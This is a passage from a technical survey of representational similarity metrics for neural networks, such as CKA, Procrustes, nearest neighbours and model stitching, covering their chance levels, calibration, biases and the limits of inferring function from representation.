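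Shi and colleagues use this ranking to explain why studies of the same models reach opposite conclusions. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks are converging on one shared representation, which in its ideal form would mean that all distances match across networks. Their evidence is that neighbours match, which is a much weaker condition.

Choosing a metric therefore means choosing what counts as the same. A reasonable rule is to list the changes to a layer that would leave the intended conclusion intact, and use a metric that ignores those changes and as few others as possible. This table applies the rule to some common purposes:

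| Metric | Changes it ignores | Score for X and Y | A question it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | Could a linear classifier find the same information in both layers? |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling, and other invertible linear maps if the same directions survive | 1 | The same question, when small directions are probably noise |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Rotation, uniform scaling, and distortions that keep the distances in order | 0.5 | Do a network and a brain recording order the same pairs from similar to dissimilar? |
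| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.62 | Which layers of two networks correspond in their main structure? |
| Procrustes, after normalising | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.26, where 0 is identical | Which of many networks form groups? |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps the neighbour sets | 0 for $k=1$, 1 for $k=2$ | Would a search for similar items return the same results? |

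CCA needs many more inputs than there are neurons. Procrustes distance also suits some questions about linear classifiers and similar readouts. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, for suitably normalised representations, the Procrustes distance between two representations limits how much the results of such readouts can differ on average.

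None of these metrics can determine whether two layers have the same individual features. Rotating layer X by 45 degrees would make each neuron respond to a mixture of language and formality, yet every metric in the table would score the rotated layer as identical to the original. Comparing individual neurons requires one of the matching methods described earlier or a metric that is sensitive to rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes such a metric, which matches neurons directly and works for layers of different widths.

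### Tests with known answers

Kornblith and colleagues tested the metrics on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. A good metric should rate each layer of one network as most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for average CCA and at most 15.1% for SVCCA. The differences between metrics were much smaller in transformers, where every metric did better than chance.

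A metric does well on this test if it ignores the effects of the seed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that a good metric must also respond to changes that matter. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components from smallest to largest. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different seeds. They also measured how well a linear classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the layer. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

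| Metric | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier's accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it squares the variances, so the directions with the most variance dominate. Suppose a layer has two directions, and the activations along one are a tenth the size of those along the other. Deleting the weaker direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995, but raises the squared Procrustes distance from 0 to about 0.01, which is still a small change but 200 times as large.

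Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations, did best on this test but failed another. By this metric, layer 7 of one BERT model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model trained from a different seed.

For a more systematic comparison, Ding and colleagues measured how well each metric tracks differences in performance. They took the best-performing representation in a set, computed its distance from all the others, and correlated the distances with the gaps in accuracy. These are the rank correlations for language models, where 1 is perfect:

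| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences unlike the training data | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

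Procrustes was the best metric or close to it on every test, while each of the other two did clearly worse on some tests. The third row also shows that seeds can meaningfully affect performance, so a metric that ignored them completely would miss those differences. All three metrics did poorly on the tests in the last two rows.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 metrics, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data about linked items). Two of its six tests compare the metrics' scores with differences between networks in accuracy or individual predictions. The other four rely on how the researchers trained the networks or on the order of the layers. In one, some networks learned from correct labels and others from random labels, and a metric should give higher similarity scores to networks trained on the same kind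 of labels.

No metric was best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best metric for vision was closely related to mutual nearest neighbours and uses the intersection over union of the two neighbour sets. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

A metric that ranks well overall can still do poorly on a particular test. The benchmark includes groups of networks that differ in how much they learned to rely on an artificial clue to the answer. CKA separated these groups perfectly for one image classifier, with a score of 1.00, but scored only 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where the best score for any metric was 0.64.

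Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first scale the layers to the same size. Scaling lowered the score for separating BERT models trained on correct and random labels from 0.86 to 0.49, but it raised the correlation with output differences in a graph network from −0.18 to 0.63. Overall size evidently carries useful information in some settings and obscures it in others.

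The benchmark is therefore most useful to someone whose question resembles one of its tests. It mostly covers the final hidden layers of classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that networks trained differently do not necessarily learn different things.

### The choice of inputs

The choice of inputs to a similarity metric can matter more than the choice of metric. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested this in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* using speech, which offers a standard independent of the models being compared. Researchers can measure the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract from a recording and use them to place each vowel on a plane. They scored 27 representations of speech in 15 languages by how well each reproduced the distances between vowels on this plane.

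RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the representations in nearly the same order, and the correlations between their rankings were 0.94 to 0.97. Much of this agreement came from easy cases, such as untrained networks, which did badly on every metric. Among the 16 trained models and standard sound measurements, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91.

Changing the vowels had a larger effect on the scores. In English, pretrained speech models scored 0.0545 higher than standard sound measurements, but this gap differed by an average of 0.146 between two random sets of five vowel categories. The number of categories had no measurable effect on the size of the gap, but it did affect how stable the rankings were. The rankings of the representations from two random sets of 14 categories had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for sets of five.

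These figures come from one domain, and the results on vowel choice come only from English. But comparing two layers on a small or narrow set of inputs raises the same problem, and switching metrics will not solve it. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing exactly which categories went into a comparison, and repeating the comparison with different rules for which inputs to include.

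## How similarity metrics give wrong scores

Even a well-chosen metric can give a high score to layers that have nothing in common, or a low score to layers that contain the same features. The score depends on the number of inputs, the width of the layers and the number of layers searched, as well as on what the networks represent.

### High scores for unrelated layers

Suppose we fill two tables with independent random numbers, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The tables are unrelated, so their similarity score should be near zero. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, and linear CKA gave a score of 0.976.

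The dot products that CKA compares include each input's dot product with itself. If the random numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, an input's dot product with itself is about $d$ in both tables. The dot product of two different inputs is zero on average and around $\sqrt{d}$ in size, with no agreement between the tables. Only the $n$ self-products match, which gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{n d^2}{n d^2 + n(n-1)d} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

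For 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, this is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. The chance level falls only when there are many more inputs than neurons:

| Inputs | 768 neurons | 4,096 neurons | 8,192 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Real layers usually have a lower chance level than this, because their activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Shi and colleagues give the exact average score after a random shuffle of one layer's inputs:

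$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $K$ is a layer's table of dot products after centring, and $\operatorname{tr} K$ is the sum of its diagonal. The participation ratio PR measures the layer's effective number of dimensions. If the activations vary equally along 50 directions and not at all along the rest, PR is 50. For two such layers, the chance level is about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, regardless of how many neurons they have.

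Width also inflates the score of layers that really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for two random layers with a shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed, whatever the true similarity. If the true CKA is 0.25, the calculation above gives about 0.85 for 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs. Kornblith and colleagues reported that CKA approached 1 as networks became wider. Researchers would have to correct for the chance level at each width before treating such a trend as evidence that wide networks learn alike.

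Other metrics have different chance levels. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ with $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, regardless of width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA stayed near zero for unrelated layers, while average CCA was most inflated when the number of neurons was close to the number of inputs.

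### Debiased CKA

The remedy for CKA is to leave out the self-products. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two layers' tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal. Write $k_i$ and $l_i$ for the sums of their $i$-th rows, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ for the sums of all their entries. An unbiased estimate of the agreement between the tables, known as the unbiased Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), is

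$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} \;-\; \frac{2\sum_i k_i l_i}{n-2} \;+\; \frac{s_K\, s_L}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

The first term multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The other two terms correct for the tables' averages. Debiased CKA then divides by each layer's agreement with itself:

$$\text{CKA}_u = \frac{\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}_u(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

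In the test with random numbers, debiasing lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001. Shi and colleagues show that debiased CKA averages exactly zero when the inputs are shuffled at random, with a typical deviation of about $\sqrt{2}/n$. For 200 inputs that is 0.007, so small negative scores are normal.

A score above zero is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models, none of which derives from another, on 200 questions. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average only fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Untrained networks evidently represent the same texts in partly similar ways, so showing that training made two networks alike requires comparing their score with that of untrained copies as well as with zero.

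Tang and colleagues tested whether CKA can reveal that one model is a modified copy of another. They took seven models and the instruction-tuned version of each, and compared all 14 with each other at one layer. Related pairs had an average debiased CKA score of 0.80 and unrelated pairs 0.65, but the two groups overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher with Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

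### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they try, the higher the best score will be by chance. Suppose unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scores follow a bell curve and are independent, the best of 4 pairs will score about 0.11 and the best of 768 pairs (24 layers against 32) about 0.13. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent, and trying more pairs raises the best score by less than this. But some layers also score higher by chance than others, and the best score tends to come from the layers that score highest by chance.

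Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and search with a permutation test, which works with any metric:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each of its rows now corresponds to the wrong input in the other network. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
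5. Sort all the highest scores, including $T$, and find the threshold $\tau$ that cuts off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of 201 scores.
6. Rescale the original score:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the raw score $T$ is 0.40 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2. A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. The test has to repeat the whole search for the highest-scoring pair of layers after each shuffle. In simulations with unrelated networks, correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest corrected score still gave deeper networks higher scores.

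The shuffles should also preserve any groups in the data. If the inputs are ten sentences from each of 100 documents, for instance, shuffling individual sentences breaks up the documents as well as the pairing between networks, so the threshold may be wrong.

### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on one shared representation. Their evidence was that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties can raise an uncorrected similarity score.

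To find out how much of the trend survives correction, Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each metric, they measured the correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to the vision models:

| Metric | Correlation with ability, before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
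| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (one family of vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for metrics that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, but hardly changed for those that compare neighbours. All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance by both kinds of metric.

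The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how close those neighbours were. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no similarity beyond chance for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They call it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour.

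Two other groups have since argued that the evidence doesn't support this restriction to local structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models share.

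After calibration, the overlap between trees generally rose with ability, as the overlap between neighbours did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight,

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_X - \log D_Y\rvert}{t}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, relative to each model's typical long distances, and $t$ sets the tolerance. As they made $t$ smaller, the scores fell and the trend flattened, for neighbours and trees alike. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

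The tree result is weaker evidence of global convergence than it first appears. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of those that the trees shared. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but the comparison did not establish that this number increases with model size.

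Shi and colleagues also object to the calibration because the threshold tends to follow the highest chance level among all the pairs of layers, which may come from a different pair than the best real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger model has a best score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.25, because one of its layers has many effective dimensions. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the small model now ranks higher, even if the layer that raised the larger model's threshold is not in its best-scoring pair.

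For the original LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Their explanation doesn't obviously cover the result for debiased CKA in the table. Debiased CKA's chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should preserve the order of any two models whose scores differ by more than the random variation from shuffling. The trend vanished anyway, perhaps because the scores differed by no more than that variation.

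The neighbourhood trend holds up against all of these criticisms, but it may not hold for every generation of models. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, reports that *Back into Plato's Cave* found no such trend among newer models.

### Low scores for identical features

Superposition can make networks with the same features look different. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that each represent the same $n$ features with only $m$ neurons. (In this part, $n$ counts features, and we assume a large supply of inputs.) An input with the list of feature values $z$ produces activations $y = Az$, where each column of $A$ is one feature's direction. The two networks have the same $z$ but different matrices, $A_a$ and $A_b$.

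Let $G = A^\top A$, the table of dot products between a network's feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, linear CKA depends only on these tables:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_a G_b)}{\lVert G_a\rVert_F\,\lVert G_b\rVert_F}$$

With $m = 100$ neurons and $n = 1{,}000$ features in random directions of length 1, each diagonal entry of $G$ is 1 in both networks, so the diagonals contribute 1,000 to the numerator. The 999,000 other entries measure accidental overlaps between features. These are typically about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ in size but don't match between the networks, so they contribute nothing to the numerator on average. They still add to the denominator, which becomes $1{,}000 + 999{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10{,}990$. The score is 1,000/10,990, or about 0.09.

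For normally distributed random directions, Liu and colleagues derive $m/(m+n+1)$, which also gives 0.09 here and is close to $m/n$ when features far outnumber neurons. RSA based on dot products has the same limit as CKA, and linear regression scores fell similarly in their simulations. Debiasing doesn't help, because the low score isn't caused by having too few inputs.

The networks may not have lost any information. If only $k$ of the $n$ features are active at a time, a result from compressed sensing shows that the number of neurons needed to recover their values is $k\ln(n/k)$, up to a constant factor. With 10 active features out of 1,000, this is about 46, so 100 neurons could well be enough.

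The order of the scores can be wrong as well. Suppose another two networks have 300 neurons and 1,000 features each, but share only 700 features. The same calculation gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{700/1{,}000}{1 + 1{,}000/300} \approx 0.16.$$

These networks share fewer features than the pair with 100 neurons, but score higher because they compress their features less. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where networks shared 70% to 100% of their features. The same effect could contribute to the apparent convergence of large models. A larger model may need less compression, and would then score higher even if its features were no more widely shared.

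Real networks may be affected less than these examples suggest. Independent random directions are close to the worst case, because networks with similar architectures and training may arrange their features in similar ways. Features also tend to occur together in real data, which the formula doesn't allow for.

Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the features that SAEs recover instead of the raw activations. They first tested this on artificial data with known features. An SAE trained using the true feature values brought the similarity close to 1, as long as there were enough neurons to recover the features. An SAE trained using only the activations, as it would be in practice, recovered much of the lost similarity but not all.

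In the pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP, one model's SAE features usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. Part of this gain may come from the method, because the two SAEs were trained jointly so that each model's features could reconstruct both models' activations. There were also twice as many features as neurons to predict from. If the SAEs were trained separately, differences between training runs could lower the score instead.

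### A few large values

A single unusual input can determine a CKA score. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, and on 1,000 inputs their activations are 1 or −1 with no correlation. CKA for two neurons is the square of their correlation, so it is 0. Now add one input on which both neurons have an activation of 100. The correlation rises to 0.91 and CKA to 0.83, although the neurons are still unrelated on the other 1,000 inputs.

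Large activations can also lower the similarity score of two layers that otherwise match perfectly. Two identical one-neuron layers have a CKA of 1. If one layer gains a second neuron that is 100 on a single input and 0 on the other 999, CKA falls to about 0.10, even if the next layer's weights on that neuron are zero, so that it has no effect on what the network does.

In 2023, Davari and colleagues studied this problem in trained networks and showed that CKA can be overly sensitive to outliers and to fairly small transformations, as Kutlu summarises. Klabunde and colleagues describe how researchers altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, while leaving the network's function almost unchanged. A CKA score, whether high or low, therefore does not prove whether two networks work alike.

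A simple check is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations, and again without the few directions that vary most. If either change moves the score a lot, the original score depended mostly on a small part of the data. A mutual nearest-neighbour score is less affected by an isolated outlier, because each input contributes only $1/n$ of the score and a very distant input is rarely a neighbour of other inputs.

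### Noisy inputs

Comparisons between vision and language models usually pair each image with one caption. But people describe the same image differently, so a language model's activations depend partly on the choice of words. Kutlu treats this variation as noise and separates it from the similarity of interest. For a particular scene, the activation vector is

$$h = \mu(\text{scene}) + \varepsilon,$$

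where $\mu$ is the average over all the captions people might write for the scene, and $\varepsilon$ is the part specific to one caption. Let $B$ be the covariance matrix of $\mu$ across scenes and $W$ the average covariance of $\varepsilon$. If the noise in the captions is unrelated to any noise in the images, CKA is a product of three factors:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \text{CKA}^* \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}, \qquad A = \frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B + W\rVert_F}$$

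$\text{CKA}^*$ is the corrected score, and $A$ is a reliability between 0 and 1. With two captions for each image, researchers can estimate the text reliability as the square root of the debiased CKA between the model's activations on the first captions and its activations on the second. Averaging the activations over $r$ captions replaces $W$ with $W/r$, so the reliability approaches 1 as $r$ increases.

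Kutlu compared 16 language models with a large DINOv2 vision model on 3,200 images. Every vision model received the same image file, so the image reliability was 1 and the correction just divides the observed score by the text reliability:

| Language model | Observed CKA | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM-L6, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
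| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 |

MiniLM-L6 had by far the highest observed score of the three models, mainly because it represents different captions of the same image more consistently. After correction, it scored slightly below Pythia-6.9B. In a second dataset, of 5,000 video clips, it scored below both larger models.

The correction also changes the trend with model size. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, the observed score on images fell from 0.438 to 0.407, while the corrected score rose slightly, from 0.655 to 0.672. The larger models were more sensitive to wording. On video clips, the observed score also fell with size, but the corrected score stayed roughly flat.

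Kutlu checked the method by using two captions per clip to predict the CKA after averaging 6, 12 or 18 other captions. The average error was at most 0.004. A similar test on images missed the accuracy target set in advance, probably because Kutlu made the predictions on one half of the images and checked them on the other.

When two language models read the same caption, its wording influences both and raises their similarity. The median CKA between pairs of language models was 0.574 when both read the same caption, but 0.193 when they read different captions of the same image. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Two models should read the same text when the question is whether they process it alike, because its wording is part of the input. To test whether they represent the same scene, they should read different captions, and the score then needs correcting for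 reliability.

The correction breaks down when reliability is close to zero. At one layer of the smallest Pythia model, the correction raised the observed CKA from 0.004 to 0.919 because the reliability was below 0.01. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the estimate, and Kutlu advises against interpreting the result.

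## When similar representations do not mean similar behaviour

Even after correcting a similarity score for all of these errors, researchers need further assumptions to conclude from a score close to 1 that two networks do the same thing, or from a low score that they do different things. Even very small networks can illustrate this.

### Same output, different hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear step between them. Such a network turns an input $x$ into a hidden representation $h = W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2h$. As in the argument for CCA, we can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix $Q$ and the second layer's by its inverse without changing the output on any input:

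$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x = W_2W_1x$$

But the hidden representation is now $Qh$. Layers X and Y from the example with four sentences are related in this way, where $Q$ multiplies the second neuron by 3 and the next layer divides its weights on that neuron by 3 to compensate. The two networks always give the same answers, yet their CKA is 0.62. Multiplying by 100 instead would lower it to 0.24. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that for some pairs of networks with the same function, linear CKA tends to zero.

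Two networks can just as easily have the same representation but different outputs. If the second layer uses only the first neuron of layer X in one network and only the second neuron in the other, the first network outputs a sentence's language and the other outputs its formality. CKA is still 1 because the hidden layers are identical.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for one class of classifiers that output probabilities, that two models can give almost the same probabilities and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The paper also defines a stricter distance between outputs. If two models are close by that distance, their representations must be similar up to an invertible linear map.

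### Why noise in the weights matters

Braun and colleagues work out every set of weights that solves a task with the lowest possible error. Most of these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one example, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and its hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic.

In the solutions with the smallest weights, however, the training data fully determine the dot products between the hidden-layer representations of the inputs. The representations in any two of these solutions therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection and have a CKA of 1. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific.

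They then ask what could push a network towards a task-specific representation. A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show the answer. Let its task be to reproduce its input, with weights $w_1 = q$ and $w_2 = 1/q$. If we add noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the input, the output is off by exactly that noise, so the expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ whatever the value of $q$. If we instead add independent noise to the two weights, the expected squared error is

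$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big((w_2+\varepsilon_2)(w_1+\varepsilon_1)x - x\big)^2\right] = \sigma^2x^2\left(q^2 + \frac{1}{q^2} + \sigma^2\right).$$

This is smallest when $q$ is 1 or −1. With $q = 10$ and a small $\sigma$, it is about 50 times larger, because a large hidden activation multiplies the noise in $w_2$.

The same thing happens in larger networks. The effect of input noise depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, from which $Q$ cancels out. Noise in the weights, suitably scaled, adds a cost proportional to

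$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. This cost does depend on $Q$, and the solutions that minimise it all have task-specific representations. Good performance on new data has no such effect, since a network can generalise equally well with a task-agnostic representation.

The hidden representations of non-linear networks can also change to some extent without changing the networks' behaviour. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image. But training alone had produced a task-specific representation, because the weights started small. Networks with rescaled or superfluous neurons also lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

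Ordinary training may therefore use little of the available freedom, especially with a penalty on large weights. Similarity scores would then be more informative about trained networks than the elephant example suggests. Braun and colleagues still warn against assuming that representation and function correspond without a specific reason to think so.

### When similarity does guarantee function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove what looks like the opposite result. In their framework, two networks turn an input $X$ into representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and $Y$ is the correct answer to some task. The conditional mutual information $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ measures how much $Z_2$ would reduce our uncertainty about $Y$ if we already knew $Z_1$. They give two definitions:

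- **Functional similarity for task $Y$:** $I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)$ and $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ are both zero, so neither representation adds anything about the answer once we know the other.
- **Representational similarity:** the same holds with the input $X$ in place of the answer $Y$, so neither adds anything about the input.

If the input determines the answer, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. When one representation adds no information about the input beyond what another contains, it can't add any about the answer either. The converse is false, because two representations can contain the same information about the answer but keep different irrelevant details.

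The two papers define similarity differently, so this does not contradict Braun and colleagues. Braun and colleagues compare what networks actually output, while Almudévar and Ortega compare what the best possible readout could output. By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, layers X and Y are perfectly similar despite their CKA of 0.62, because each can be recovered from the other. The networks that report language and formality also count as functionally similar for both tasks, because an ideal second layer could read either property from their shared hidden layer.

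Real readouts have limited power, so Almudévar and Ortega also give a version that counts only usable information, which is what a chosen family of predictors can extract. The family might contain all linear maps, or only rotations with uniform scaling. Layers X and Y are perfectly similar under the larger family but not under the smaller one. The guarantee still holds as long as applying two maps from the family in succession gives another map in the family.

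In a test of the guarantee on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the share of pairs with high functional similarity approached 100% as representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity were functionally similar too.

But the proof covers only perfect similarity, and a representation can score just below 1 and still fail completely at a task. Almudévar and Ortega score similarity by how much of each representation's variance the other can explain. In the earlier example, a layer loses the weaker of its two directions, whose activations are a tenth the size of the other's, and the score is $1 - 0.01/1.01 \approx 0.99$. The reduced layer is still useless for a task that depends entirely on the missing direction.

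*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree on average over many possible tasks. Two representations can therefore score high and still disagree on the one task that matters to a researcher. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that these metrics were not designed to show that two networks share a mechanism or circuit.

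### Model stitching

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method:

1. Take two trained networks, a sender $A$ and a receiver $B$, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to layer $\ell$ and the receiver's layers after it.
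3. Join them with a small trainable layer $s$, usually linear, and train only that layer on the receiver's task.
4. Compare the combined network's error with the receiver's own:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_s\, L(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le \ell}) - L(B)$$

The joining layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. To check that theirs had not done so, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high.

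Image classifiers trained from different seeds could be stitched together at every layer with at most 3% more error. Networks that had learned their representations without labels could also be stitched into networks trained with labels. In one such comparison, stitching added at most 3% error at any layer, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. One reason the two measures differ is that a stitch can give useless neurons a weight of zero, while those neurons can still change CKA. For example, adding 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer lowers its CKA with the original.

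Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA gives the same score in both directions. For example, stitching early layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved that network. Because the result can depend on the direction, Almudévar and Ortega require stitching to work both ways before calling two layers functionally similar. They also prove that the stitching penalty, when positive, equals the usable information about the task that the receiver's layer has and the sender's lacks.

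*Model Stitching* (2023) raised an early doubt by finding that late layers of one network worked well in place of much earlier layers of another. The researchers had expected each layer to fit only a few nearby layers in the other network.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that successful stitching is poor evidence that two networks represent the same information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that each digit always had its own colour. The receiver network had learned to recognise digits by shape, and one sender network had seen only patches of plain colour. When the two were stitched together and tested on the coloured digits, they did better than the receiver alone.

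On these images, colour and shape are co-extensive, like having a heart and having a kidney. Colour reveals the digit perfectly, so the sender has all the information the task needs. The result therefore agrees with Almudévar and Ortega's definition, by which the two networks can be functionally similar for this task without being representationally similar. But it would be wrong to conclude from the successful stitch that both networks recognise shapes, as changing the colours would show.

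Smith and colleagues then trained the stitch to map colour patches, instead of digits, to a receiver that had learned from greyscale digits. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task. They also replaced the sender with random noise, using one random vector for each class with small variations added. With an ImageNet classifier as the receiver, accuracy reached 100% in the later layers.

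Their explanation is that stitching mostly requires the sender to keep the classes in separate clusters. Linear algebra shows why that can be enough. If ten clusters have centres $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$ that are linearly independent, a matrix $S$ exists with

$$Sc_k = t_k \quad\text{for } k = 1,\dots,10,$$

whatever targets $t_k$ we choose. The stitch can therefore send each cluster to a point that the receiver already recognises as the right class. When Smith and colleagues made the clusters noisier, so that they overlapped more, accuracy fell.

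The experiment with coloured digits is the stronger objection because it follows normal practice, whereas the experiments with colour patches and noise train the stitch on data unlike the receiver's own. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a suitable linear map.

### A stricter stitching test

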